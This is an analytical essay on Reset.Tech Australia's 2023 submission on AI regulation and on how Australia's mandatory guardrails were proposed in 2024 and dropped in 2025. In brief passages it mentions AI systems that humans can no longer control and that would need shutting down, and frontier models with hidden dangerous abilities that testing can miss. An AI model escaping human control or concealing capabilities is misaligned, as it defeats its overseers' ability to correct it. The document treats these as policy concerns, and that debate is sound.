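# Reset.Tech Australia's 2023 submission on AI regulation and what the Australian government did next

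## The 2023 consultation and the rules Australia already had

Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) is a ten-page submission to the Australian government on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Reset.Tech, a policy group that works on technology and democracy, opposed voluntary and industry-written rules and argued for binding ones, with regulators or legislators drafting the criteria. The government moved towards that position in September 2024, when it proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but abandoned them in December 2025. In November 2024 the government also announced that it would legislate a digital duty of care for online services. Reset.Tech put forward that separate idea the same year, in its work on online safety law, and the phrase does not appear in the 2023 submission.

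### The discussion paper

The submission responded to *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, a discussion paper that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 1 June 2023. In a discussion paper, officials describe a problem, suggest options and invite comment without committing the government to act. The department extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August, according to its page *Responsible AI Australia have your say* (2023). It received 510 submissions and published 447 or 448 of them; its *Published responses* page gives both figures.

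Officials were looking for gaps in Australia's existing rules. The government set aside some large subjects, including jobs, national security, intellectual property and purely military AI. It also wanted Australians to use more AI. The department attributed low adoption partly to low public trust, as senators later noted in *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of a parliamentary committee report. The department hoped better rules would raise that trust.

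Reset.Tech counted eight challenges in the paper: harmful uses, inaccuracy, bias, privacy violations, the scale at which AI operates, weak accountability and transparency, deception and lack of consent, and ownership. The harmful uses included deepfakes that interfere with democratic processes and systems that encourage self-harm, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023). As examples of bias, the department gave software for predicting reoffending that disproportionately targets minorities, grading algorithms that favour students at higher-performing schools, and recruitment algorithms that prefer men. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cornwalls, also includes the department's concern that companies with large datasets could keep competitors out of the market.

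The department attached a draft of a risk-based approach as a possible remedy, meaning regulation whose duties grow with the harm a system or use could cause. Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), another law firm's note, calls this the department's favoured model. North (2023), in *Calculated risk*, found no commitment to it, though he thought a risk-based model likely. North is probably closer to right, since the department called the framework only a "possible draft". Its direction was still clear enough, because seven of its twenty questions were about the risk-based approach.

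The draft had three levels:

| Level | Impact | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations, general chatbots | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring |
| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Loan assessment, hiring software, chatbots that direct people to emergency services | Fuller self-assessment, human involvement at meaningful points, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
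| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | The strictest duties, including external audits |

The risk level depends more on the use than on the technology. A chatbot that directs customers to a service is low risk, but Sidley noted that a similar one dealing with vulnerable people in a medical setting could be high risk. Mellis and Thomas explained in *An AI balancing act* (2023), an article for the law firm MinterEllison, that an organisation would assess the risk level of its own application and work out its duties from that. Those duties came from a common list: impact assessments, notices to users, human sign-off on some decisions, explanations of results, staff training, and monitoring with documentation. North doubted that all of these would work. Human sign-off is hard to sustain when a system makes decisions in bulk, and a true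 explanation may not be technically possible for some machine-learning systems.

This framework seems to be what Reset.Tech meant by the paper's "template risk assessment". The group called it a good start, but read the template as requiring review by a regulator or by peers only for "very high risk" uses, and wanted that review for high-risk and perhaps medium-risk uses too. The draft had no level called "very high risk". Reset.Tech presumably meant the top level, whose impacts the department described as very high, but the mismatch makes it unclear how far down the scale the group wanted outside review to reach. The draft also had no category of forbidden uses, unlike the European Union's proposed AI Act, although the department asked in a separate question whether it should ban some applications.

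Reset.Tech answered three of the twenty questions, and its headings paraphrase them. The department's own wording, which Cornwalls reprinted, was somewhat different:

- Question 9 was about transparency across the life of an AI system. The department asked "where and when transparency will be most critical and valuable" for reducing risks and improving public trust. It also asked for views on mandating transparency in the private and public sectors, and on how to implement such a mandate.
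- Question 14 was "Do you support a risk-based approach for addressing potential AI risks?" Anyone who answered no could suggest a better approach.
- Question 20 was whether that approach should be "a voluntary or self-regulation tool or be mandated through regulation". The department asked as well whether it should apply to public organisations, private ones or both, and to developers, deployers or both.

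Developers build or adapt an AI model or application, and deployers supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. Reset.Tech left the second half of question 20 out of its heading, and its answer does not discuss how duties should be divided between developers and deployers.

### Voluntary codes, co-regulation and binding rules

Question 20 gave respondents a choice between voluntary and mandatory rules. Much of Australia's regulation of digital platforms fell between the two, and Reset.Tech based its case on two existing schemes, one voluntary and the other partly voluntary.

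The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation was a form of self-regulation, meaning that the industry wrote the rules and companies could choose whether to follow them. The Digital Industry Group, an association of technology companies, launched the code in 2021. It applies only to companies that sign it. Signatories commit to having safeguards against harm from false content and to reporting publicly each year on what they have done, while several of the other commitments are optional. When Reset.Tech wrote its submission, the signatories were Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitter. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, monitored their performance but could not fine them for breaking their commitments.

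Under co-regulation an industry still drafts the rules, but it does so under a law, and a regulator accepts or rejects the draft and can then enforce it. The Online Safety Act 2021 has a procedure of this kind, under the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines, app stores and hosting services. The Commissioner can ask an association that represents a section to write a code.
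2. The association drafts the code, publishes the draft, invites comments from the public and from companies in the section, and considers what they say.
3. It submits the finished code to the Commissioner, who assesses, above all, whether it contains appropriate safeguards for the community.
4. If the code passes, the Commissioner registers it. It then covers every company in that section of the industry, including those that had no part in the drafting.
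5. If a company breaks a registered code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply, and a company that ignores the direction risks a civil penalty.
6. If the code fails, the Commissioner can write an industry standard for that section instead, which is binding from the start.

The Commissioner can also send a draft back for revision between the third and last steps, as happened with the industry's first codes. The procedure mattered for AI because the department suggested in its discussion paper that codes under this Act might deal with some harms from AI. One of its examples was using algorithms to detect harmful content and show it to fewer people.

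The standard in the sixth step is the kind of binding regulation Reset.Tech wanted, in which a public authority writes the rule and companies have to obey it. In 2023 the government was planning a similar scheme for disinformation. ACMA would get powers to demand information and records, and could write its own standard if the industry's code fell short. Both the existing scheme and the planned one treated binding rules as a fallback. Reset.Tech wanted regulators to start with them, because it believed people are harmed while a government waits for the industry's own rules to fail.

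In setting out the department's options, the lawyers Mellis and Thomas noted that companies can write a voluntary code faster than Parliament can pass a law, and can change it more easily. Co-regulation keeps some of that flexibility and adds legal penalties. Legislation sets out most clearly what a company must do and what happens if it does not, but it adapts slowly, and they warned that it could discourage innovation or cut Australians off from AI developed abroad. They added that a government can start with voluntary guidance and turn it into law later.

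### General laws that applied to AI

Australia had no statute specifically about AI in 2023. It had voluntary guidance, chiefly the 2019 AI Ethics Framework, whose eight principles include fairness, privacy protection and accountability. The principles came from the government rather than industry, so they were not self-regulation in the sense above.

Existing law still covered much of what companies did with AI. Mellis and Thomas distinguished laws that apply across the economy from those for a single sector, such as the therapeutic goods rules, which cover AI used as a medical device. Among the economy-wide laws, the Privacy Act 1988 governs the personal information that goes into an AI system. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had already breached Australian privacy law by collecting people's biometric data from the internet without telling them. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits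 misleading conduct, whether or not an algorithm is involved. Anti-discrimination law applies to decisions in a range of settings. Under the Online Safety Act, the eSafety Commissioner could require the removal of child sexual exploitation material and images of people published without their consent, even if they were AI-generated.

The department's second question was whether these laws were adequate, and a group of legal scholars in Sydney gave one of the more detailed answers. UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023) identifies a gap in consumer law around "dark patterns", interfaces that exploit psychological biases to steer people into purchases or disclosures they do not want. Companies can use machine learning to test and personalise these designs very quickly. The Consumer Law covers designs that mislead, but a design can manipulate people without misleading them, and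 Australia then had no general ban on unfair trading practices.

The scholars saw a different weakness in discrimination law, whose drafters had prejudiced or fallible people in mind, not bad statistical models. An organisation can avoid direct discrimination by deleting race or sex from its data, but its model can still disadvantage the same group through other variables. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, later told the Senate inquiry that discrimination law already covers new technology and that its principles do not change. The two positions are compatible, because a law can apply to an algorithm and still catch few of the cases in which the algorithm does harm.

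The scholars concluded that Australia should repair its existing laws and did not need to define AI in legislation. They cited Robodebt, the automated scheme the government used to pursue welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. Robodebt did great damage with ordinary explicit programming, so a law limited to machine learning would not have covered it. Other respondents wanted a dedicated law. According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), industry groups tended to prefer amendments and guidance under existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to ask for new legislation. Together, respondents named at least ten bodies of law that might need updating or clarifying.

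### Reset.Tech Australia

Reset.Tech Australia describes itself as an "independent, non-partisan policy initiative" that uses advocacy, research and civic engagement to strengthen democracy in the context of technology. It is the Australian affiliate of Reset, an international initiative against digital threats to democracy. The submission does not name the organisation's funders.

Reset.Tech came to AI from work on platform regulation, particularly where it affected children. In 2022 it had published *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children*, which criticised the online industry's draft safety codes, and it had polled Australians on who should write such codes. It had also followed the drafting closely, and its submission mentions how often civil society groups were asked to take part and how much of their time this took. Its evidence reflects this background, since both of the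 Australian failures it relied on involved online platforms and neither scheme had been a test of AI regulation as such. Reset.Tech argued that the lesson applied to AI because many of the companies involved were also leaders in using AI, and nothing suggested they would behave differently the second time.

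## What the submission argued

Reset.Tech Australia made six recommendations:

1. Australia should avoid voluntary and co-regulatory models, which are ineffective and out of step with practice abroad.
2. It should take a risk-based approach, but regulators or legislators should draft the criteria for each risk level.
3. The precautionary principle should guide how risks are identified and reduced. On this principle, serious possible harm justifies preventive action before the evidence is conclusive.
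4. Data provenance should matter both for transparency and for risk ratings. It covers where a system's data came from, and how and with what consent someone collected it.
5. Risk ratings and safeguards should take account of consumer choice, including privacy and meaningful consent.
6. Any rules should enshrine the best interests of children and young people.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) found common support for a risk-based approach across a sample of submissions, including those from Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Submitters agreed less about binding rules. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group, also wanted them, while OpenAI encouraged voluntary commitments until governments had an adequate framework.

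Reset.Tech also argued that "data policy is AI policy", citing the AI Now Institute, a research group. It said that a few powerful companies had acquired massive datasets, and that harmful content resulted from this concentration and from dubious business practices. It therefore wanted privacy and competition law to address much of the harm, and thought it dangerous to treat AI purely as a problem of online content.

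### The case against industry codes

Reset.Tech's main evidence was the first set of industry-drafted online safety codes, but it counted them inconsistently. It wrote that industry had developed only one code under the Online Safety Act, and two pages later that the eSafety Commissioner had accepted six and permanently rejected two. Both counts were wrong in July 2023. The Commissioner had decided in June to register five of the eight codes and refuse two, and had sent the search engine code back for revision. The Commissioner did not accept a sixth code until September.

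The two refusals support Reset.Tech's complaint. One code did not require file storage services such as iCloud and Google Drive to detect known child sexual abuse material, and the other did not require email and some partially encrypted messaging services to do so. The Commissioner called such requirements "non-negotiable". Her office had been working with the industry since mid-2021, and the associations had already revised both codes once in response to her concerns.

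Reset.Tech also claimed that the codes set lower standards than the rest of the world. This came from Farthing (2022), in *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people*, which compared the industry's drafts with rules from Britain, Ireland and California on three points:

| Issue | Australian industry drafts | Rules by regulators or legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts private by default | Under 16 | Under 18 in all three places |
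| Children's precise location | Services must not broadcast it by default | Services must not collect it by default in all three places |
| Child sexual abuse material | Social media companies must report it if they also believe it is evidence of a serious and immediate threat | A British bill required companies to report all of it once aware |

These are substantial differences, but the drafts dated from September 2022. The industry later made what the Commissioner called "significant amendments", and Reset.Tech did not update the comparison. Farthing also listed how Instagram set up a new account for a 17-year-old in 13 places. The account was private by default in the three places with rules from regulators or legislators, and in the other ten Instagram asked the user to choose. This suggests that such rules change products, but it cannot show whether a binding code written by industry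 would have done the same.

A simpler weakness of the voluntary misinformation code was that its eight signatories did not include BitChute, Odysee or Telegram, which Reset.Tech described as known vectors of false content. The media regulator also saw limited evidence that the code was influencing platforms' decisions, partly because many of their examples of action concerned content the code did not cover (ACMA 2022). A year later it credited a revised code with a better definition of harm, but still saw an "urgent need" for more transparency about what platforms were doing and how well it worked (ACMA 2023). These findings are better evidence against the code than the number of signatories, since a code with few members could still have changed how those members behaved.

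Reset.Tech's evidence on public opinion was a December 2022 YouGov poll of 1,502 adults (Farthing gives 1,508). Only 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes. When asked who should write codes for children, 73% preferred the eSafety Commissioner for online safety and 76% preferred the Information Commissioner for privacy. The poll is good evidence that Australians distrusted social media companies to write codes, but it did not cover AI, and public distrust of a code does not show that the code is ineffective.

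Reset.Tech also disputed the assumption that codes are easier on business. It argued that companies writing a code have to review the law, deal with regulators, consult vulnerable communities and draft public policy, a skill many of them lack. Smaller firms end up relying on large international platforms to lead, and those platforms then shape the market the smaller firms operate in. This is plausible, but Reset.Tech gave no costs and quoted no small firm. Having a regulator write the rules would spare companies the drafting, but they would still have to comply.

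The international evidence was uneven. The European Union had replaced its voluntary disinformation code with legal duties, which is a close precedent. Reset.Tech noted that the British government had proposed non-binding AI principles in March 2023, but saw a change of direction in the prime minister's call for "guardrails" in May and his choice of an advocate of caution to lead an AI taskforce. In the same month as the submission, an industry body, Communications Alliance (2023), cited Britain as a model of the voluntary approach. Communications Alliance described British policy at the time more accurately, because a speech and an appointment had not made the principles binding.

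### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Reset.Tech applied its conclusions about platforms to AI because some of the same companies were involved in both. This is reasonable for Google, Meta and Microsoft. It is weaker for the banks, employers and hospitals that the discussion paper also covered, since they had not written the platform codes and many already answered to other regulators.

The search engine code is a counterexample, although it came too late for the submission. After Microsoft and Google announced they would build generative AI into their search engines, the eSafety Commissioner decided that the draft code was no longer fit for purpose, and the industry rewrote it. According to the Commissioner's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, the new version requires search companies to reduce the risk that their AI features generate synthetic child abuse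 material. Within about three months, the industry had drafted a rule on generative AI that the regulator was willing to enforce.

However, conditions were favourable because the material was already illegal, a few large companies dominated the market, and the Commissioner could write the rule herself if they failed. She used the same threat in 2025. Everingham reported in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* that she asked for further commitments before registering five more industry drafts, including one that covered AI systems. Co-regulation probably depends heavily on a regulator who is prepared to refuse a weak draft, and no Australian regulator had that power over AI in general.

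Reset.Tech's harshest claim was that the safety and misinformation codes were "no more protective than having no regulation". The evidence does not support this for the online safety codes, which were binding on whole sections of the industry and carried penalties of nearly $700,000 a day for continuing breaches. The first five were registered in June 2023 and became enforceable six months later, so nobody could have measured their effect in July 2023. The claim is closer to the truth for the misinformation code, given ACMA's doubts, but platforms reported so poorly that it was hard to tell what the code had achieved.

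The argument about delay is stronger. Work on the safety codes began about two and a half years before the first of them became enforceable, and Reset.Tech was right that people could be harmed in the meantime. Having the government write the rules would not have removed all of that delay. In September 2023 the Commissioner was still preparing draft standards for the two sections whose codes she had refused.

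Reset.Tech's submission left out another argument Farthing had used, which would have suited AI well. Under an old Australian government handbook on regulation, self-regulation was feasible only if there was no strong public interest concern, the risk was low and the market could fix the problem. High-risk AI fails that test regardless of how the platform codes turned out. But the test might allow voluntary rules for low-risk AI such as a spam filter, and Reset.Tech's first recommendation made no such exception.

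### Who sets the risk level

Reset.Tech supported risk-based regulation because it had proved flexible elsewhere, did not single out particular companies or platforms, and would match rules in major export markets. But it supported this approach only if companies could not set their own risk ratings without oversight. A higher rating brings more duties and costs, so companies that rate themselves have a reason to choose a low one. Reset.Tech wanted regulators or legislators to write the criteria and regulators to review how companies applied them.

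Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023), from a national centre on automated decision-making, described the same problem in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* and explained why it is hard to avoid. The developer or deployer usually knows most about a system's risks but also has a reason to understate them. The researchers suggested that the law could require companies to publish some of their assessments. It could also give each kind of system a default rating and let a company show that its own system deserved a lower one, which would use the company's knowledge while leaving it with the burden of proof. Reset.Tech's submission has less detail on how officials would get the information they need.

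Reset.Tech wanted two changes to the department's draft besides wider outside review. Like Electronic Frontiers Australia, it asked for a category of "unacceptable risks" that nobody could accept under any circumstances. It also wanted "terminal obligations", apparently a duty to shut a system down once humans could no longer control it. Reset.Tech did not explain in the submission who would decide that control had been lost, or how a developer would shut down copies that other people already had.

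The most unusual part of the scheme was its proposal on training data. If a developer could not show that people had consented to the use of their data, and the use also failed a "fair and reasonable" test, the model might be rated high-risk or unacceptable by default. Elsewhere Reset.Tech went further, writing that AI using data of questionable provenance "must always be designated high risk". It did not define the test or explain what would separate a high-risk model from an unacceptable one.

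The submission's main example was children's data, which developers often collect for training sets without adequate consent from parents. Developers may later stop the model from producing content about children, but Reset.Tech argued that this does not undo the original collection. It also worried about "redundant capacities", by which it seems to have meant abilities that a model picks up from its data and that nobody intended to use.

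This rule would have made many more systems high-risk than the department's draft, which rated a general chatbot low risk. Developers train most large language models on text from the web, usually without asking the people who wrote it, so Reset.Tech's rule could have made almost all of these models high-risk even for trivial uses. The rating would also have been a less useful guide to danger, because a model may be harmless or harmful in use whether or not its training data was properly obtained. Communications Alliance wanted nearly the opposite, with legal protection for research collaborations and for the incidental use of web data in training.

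### Transparency, consent and children

Reset.Tech divided transparency into three kinds:

- Procedural transparency covers how people build and oversee an algorithm.
- Content transparency covers where the data came from, and whether its collection and processing complied with the Privacy Act.
- Outcome-based transparency covers how developers test, adjust and use the system and its outputs. It includes assessments of the effect on individuals, and a clear statement of what the developer does not know about how the system might behave.

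Reset.Tech wanted organisations to report regularly throughout an AI system's life to a regulator, a dedicated oversight body or the user, depending on the system. It also wanted people to be able to tell which content is synthetic.

The same duties would apply to government and business. Private companies often do public work with AI, and public data often trains private systems, so a rule for only one sector would leave gaps. Reset.Tech saw no need to exempt companies to protect trade secrets, because it thought they could be meaningfully transparent without revealing them. This is more plausible for a description of where data came from than for a full account of how a developer tuned a model, and the submission does not discuss where to draw the line.

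Reset.Tech wanted people to be able to opt out of AI that affects them, including recommendation algorithms and automated decisions. It added that asking people to opt in is often more powerful. The advertising technology industry was resisting an opt-out from targeted advertising in the Privacy Act reforms at the time, and Reset.Tech expected similar resistance over AI.

Reset.Tech argued that children need special attention because companies and governments now collect data about them from before birth. A heart murmur recorded by a baby monitor could in principle affect an insurance decision 60 years later. Reset.Tech also gave real examples. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to help decide school leavers' grades. It systematically marked down pupils from low-income areas, and the government abandoned the results after a public outcry. New South Wales also uses an algorithm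 to convert school results into university entrance ranks, although Reset.Tech said nobody had accused that one of bias. The British case supports equal duties for the public sector particularly well, because no code for technology companies would have covered a government's own grading system.

The submission never uses the phrase "duty of care", but some of its demands come close to one. Organisations would have to assess risks continuously, take precautions and consider children's best interests, which would require them to look for harm before anyone complained. They would also have to shut down an uncontrollable system. But Reset.Tech did not ask for a general legal obligation to prevent foreseeable harm, or propose a penalty for failing to prevent it. Weatherall and colleagues thought any risk-based scheme needed something like this. They argued that companies would have little reason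 to reduce the risks they found unless the law made them liable for the resulting harm and someone could enforce it.

### Objections from industry and researchers

Communications Alliance, which had helped draft the online safety codes, directly opposed Reset.Tech on binding rules. It wanted a voluntary, "light-touch" approach. It argued that existing laws had so far dealt with AI "quite capably", and that the government should first thoroughly analyse any gaps. It also argued that regulating early risked "getting it wrong" and driving away investment. Its best evidence was the European Union's AI Act, which legislators had to amend to cover large language models before it became law.

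Reset.Tech argued that regulation helps innovation. It quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which had concluded in 2021 that effective regulation gives companies room to experiment without worrying about legal or reputational trouble. Regulation would also give the public the confidence to use AI and keep foreign markets open to exporters. Clear rules that matched Europe's would let Australian start-ups know what to expect.

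Neither side measured the effect of regulation on investment. They disagreed largely about timing. Communications Alliance wanted Australia to watch other countries and learn from their mistakes, which makes sense if bad rules are hard to repeal and the harm in the meantime is small. Reset.Tech's precautionary approach makes more sense if the harm could be serious or hard to reverse. Its point about certainty also depends on stable rules, because a law that needs constant amendment would give businesses little certainty.

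The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and ethics, objected instead to the risk levels themselves in its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023). A system can have a high risk of discriminating unfairly and a low risk of spreading misinformation, and a single rating hides that difference. Because safeguards work against particular risks, a standard list for every "high-risk" system will miss some dangers and impose pointless costs elsewhere. The institute preferred to update existing laws and the rules for each sector, with a new expert body to help regulators.

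Reset.Tech's proposals do not address this criticism. Reset.Tech wanted to stop companies from choosing too low a risk level, but even an honest regulator that chose the right level could prescribe the wrong safeguards. The criticism applies most strongly to a fixed list of safeguards like the department's. A risk-based law could instead require each organisation to find and manage the risks of its own system, and the continuous assessments Reset.Tech proposed would have partly done this.

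The Gradient Institute wanted new AI law for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Some of a model's abilities emerge unpredictably as developers train it with more computing power, and these might include helping people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Tests can miss such an ability, and a user may later trigger it with the right prompt. Rules about use would then come too late, so the institute wanted the law to regulate development, under standards agreed between countries.

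Reset.Tech's data rule would also have applied to models before deployment, but it dealt with consent and fairness, so a developer could have complied with it and still built a dangerous model. Its shutdown duty would have begun only after humans had lost control. The Gradient Institute wanted developers to show that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, as the makers of medicines must. But it acknowledged that nobody can guarantee that testing will find every dangerous ability, so any such standard would have to specify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

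## Mandatory guardrails: proposed in 2024, dropped in 2025

The Australian Government published an interim response to the 2023 consultation on 17 January 2024. According to its notice of the response, officials had read the submissions and heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. In the response, the government reported broad agreement among submitters that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm, and concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred.

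Despite these findings, the government promised only to "consider and consult on the case for" mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, meaning legally required steps such as testing and disclosure. It left open whether to use existing laws or a new one, and it wanted low-risk uses to continue "largely unimpeded". Voluntary measures would come first. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the industry minister, Ed Husic, listed a voluntary AI Safety Standard, voluntary labelling of AI-generated material and an expert advisory group as immediate steps.

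Reset.Tech's name does not appear in the body of the interim response. The government quoted UNICEF and an insurance technology group, and based a diagram of harms on the submission from Weatherall and colleagues' research centre. It also recorded the objection that companies assessing themselves would underestimate their risks, which both Reset.Tech and Weatherall and colleagues had raised. Reset.Tech's position was common in 2023, and there is no evidence that its submission influenced the government.

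### The 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. A system could count as high-risk in two ways. The first depended on its use, which an organisation would judge by six principles:

- (a) harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
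- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law
- (f) the severity and extent of the harms in (a) to (e)

Principle (f) would have decided most cases, since many systems pose some small risk to someone. It covered the number of people affected, the likelihood of harm and the effectiveness of any safeguards already in place. The last factor was a possible loophole, because a company could cite its own safeguards to argue that the mandatory ones did not apply.

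The second way was to be a general-purpose AI model, one that people can use or adapt for many purposes. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a harm is foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. It proposed to cover all general-purpose models, although elsewhere in the paper it described the category as including only advanced, highly capable ones. It also asked whether a threshold of computing power would be a better test.

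Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have had to follow ten guardrails:

1. Publish an account of who is responsible for the system and how the organisation will comply.
2. Identify risks and reduce them throughout the system's life.
3. Secure the system, and manage the quality and provenance of its data.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure a person can understand the system, intervene and, where necessary, reverse a decision.
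6. Tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them and when they are dealing with AI, and try to make AI-generated content detectable.
7. Give people a way to complain or challenge a result.
8. Share information about risks between developers and deployers.
9. Keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance.
10. Carry out a "conformity assessment" before release, to show that the system meets the other guardrails, and repeat it periodically.

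Developers would also have had to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent abilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government. This partly addressed the Gradient Institute's concern about frontier models, but the department did not propose a minimum level of safety for release.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard was similar but had no legal force. The department presented it as a way for businesses to start adopting practices that a later law might require.

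There were three options for making the guardrails binding. Under the first, agencies would add them to the laws they already administered, sector by sector. Under the second, Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in a single framework law, but the definitions would bind nobody until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. The third was an AI Act enforceable on its own, with an independent regulator and exemptions where existing law was already adequate, as it might be for medical devices. Only the third would reliably have covered developers as well as deployers, because the first two depended on the scope of existing laws.

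### How close it came to the submission

| What Reset.Tech wanted | What the department proposed |
|---|---|
| Binding rules | Binding rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models |
| Official criteria for each risk level | Official principles, which organisations would apply to their own systems |
| Outside review of high-risk systems | A conformity assessment, which the developer might carry out itself |
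| The precautionary principle | A preventive approach, with no precautionary test in the guardrails |
| A category of unacceptable risks | A question about whether to ban some uses |
| Risk ratings that depend on data provenance | Duties to record provenance and disclose data sources |
| Meaningful consent and a right to opt out | Notice and a way to complain, but no right to opt out |
| Children's best interests | No separate rule for children |

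The department accepted Reset.Tech's central demand for binding rules. It also wrote approvingly of the precautionary principle, noting that regulators use it for medicines, chemicals and food safety. But companies would still have made the first judgement about their own risk level, which Reset.Tech had warned against. The department thought a third party or a regulator might do the conformity assessments, but it was unsure whether enough organisations had the expertise.

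The department's proposal would have required developers to obtain data legally, document its origin and exclude child sexual abuse material. This test was narrower than Reset.Tech's, because a developer can obtain data legally without meaningful consent. Poor data provenance also would not have raised a system's risk rating. The two schemes might still have covered many of the same models, because the department wanted to include all general-purpose ones.

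The proposal gave little attention to consumer choice and even less to children. Under principle (c), an adverse legal effect mattered more if people could not reasonably opt out of the system. The department mentioned harmful content aimed at young people, but its examples of groups who might suffer disproportionately were women and culturally and linguistically diverse communities. A child's best interests might still have counted under principle (a), because Australia is a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but the department did not make that connection.

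The proposal also had no equivalent of the duty Reset.Tech suggested to shut down a system that humans could no longer control. Organisations would have needed a way to intervene, and might have reconsidered deployment if a risk was severe enough. The department thought the likelihood of losing control was unclear because researchers had done little work on it.

### The Senate inquiry and the reversal

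A Senate committee was also examining AI adoption at the time, and Reset.Tech made a submission to it, number 148 in the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*. The senators quoted many submitters in their chapter on regulation, but not Reset.Tech. In their final Parliament of Australia report of November 2024, they went further than the department and recommended the third option, a dedicated AI law for the whole economy. They wanted principles for defining high risk, plus a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models.

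Their main reason was that amending laws one sector at a time would leave gaps and inconsistencies. They had also asked Amazon, Google and Meta about training data and received evasive answers. Meta confirmed that it had trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. It did not say whether these included photos of children posted by adults, or posts by users who were children at the time. Meta's response is better evidence for Reset.Tech's concern about children's data than the baby monitor example in its submission, because it concerns data that a real company had already used.

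Some organisations did not want an AI Act. The Digital Industry Group, which had launched the misinformation code, asked the government to consider clarifying and strengthening existing laws first. The public broadcaster SBS thought a separate law could duplicate rules that already applied.

Husic left the industry portfolio in May 2025. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, argued in its interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology* that work on the mandatory guardrails should stop until the government had finished reviewing existing laws. The commission reasoned that many harms from AI are familiar ones that those laws can address. It said the government should fix any gaps, if possible with rules that apply to any technology, and make rules specific to AI only as a last resort. The commission thought regulatory mistakes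 could be very costly, since it estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

The government went further than a pause and left the guardrails out of its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, relying on existing laws instead. The plan's goals were to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. In its *Response* to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, some sixteen months after the committee's final report, the Australian Government (2026) said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It replied by theme and did not directly say whether it accepted or rejected the call for an AI Act.

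The main new institution was the Australian AI Safety Institute, funded with A$29.8 million over four years. It tests the most advanced models and advises ministers and regulators. It is not a regulator itself, so if it found a dangerous ability in a model, another body would need the legal power to act.

### The case for existing law, and the answer to it

The government argued that Australia already had strong protections and could adapt them as new risks appeared. In 2024, the department had listed the practical advantages of this approach: businesses and regulators know the existing laws, companies in a single sector avoid duplicate duties, and officials can learn as they go. Investment probably influenced the decision too. In its reply to the Senate, the government noted that Australia had attracted the world's second-highest investment in data centres in 2024, worth US$6.7 billion.

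Online safety provides the best evidence for this approach. In June 2024 the eSafety Commissioner registered her own binding standard for one of the two sections of the industry whose codes she had refused. It covers platforms that distribute open-source models and the highest-risk consumer services for generating content with AI. Its requirements include risk assessments and efforts to stop users from generating illegal material. The Commissioner wrote the standard under an existing law, so Australia did not need an AI Act to get the kind of regulation Reset.Tech wanted. But the standard deals with the most seriously harmful content, and few other regulators have comparable powers over AI.

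The department had itself identified many of the problems with relying on existing law. Many existing laws apply to the businesses that use AI, not to those that develop it. Regulators can impose duties before release only where their laws already allow it, and some may lack the money, technical skill or will to act. The department expected a sector-by-sector approach to produce uneven rules and take longer than a single reform. The December 2025 policy was even weaker than that approach because it included no commitment to put the ten guardrails into sector laws.

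Which side is right depends largely on the kind of harm. If AI mostly causes familiar harms such as discrimination and fraud, better enforcement and some amendments may be enough. This argument is less convincing for harms that spread quickly or are hard to reverse, because a later remedy may not help much. The Productivity Commission's approach also relies on the government finishing its reviews, and in April 2026 work on privacy, copyright and the government's own automated decisions was still under way.

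### A CV scanner under three sets of rules

One of the department's examples of a high-risk system was a service that scans CVs and decides whether applicants are suitable for a job. It could shut people out of work and discriminate against certain groups. The department cited Amazon, which had scrapped a hiring program that favoured men.

Under Reset.Tech's scheme, a regulator or Parliament would have written the criteria for rating the scanner. The 2023 discussion paper rated hiring software as medium risk, a level at which Reset.Tech was less definite about outside review. But the rating could have risen to high or unacceptable if the developer had trained the scanner on old job applications without consent and in a way that failed the "fair and reasonable" test. Applicants could have opted out of the automated decision. The same rules would have applied to companies and government agencies.

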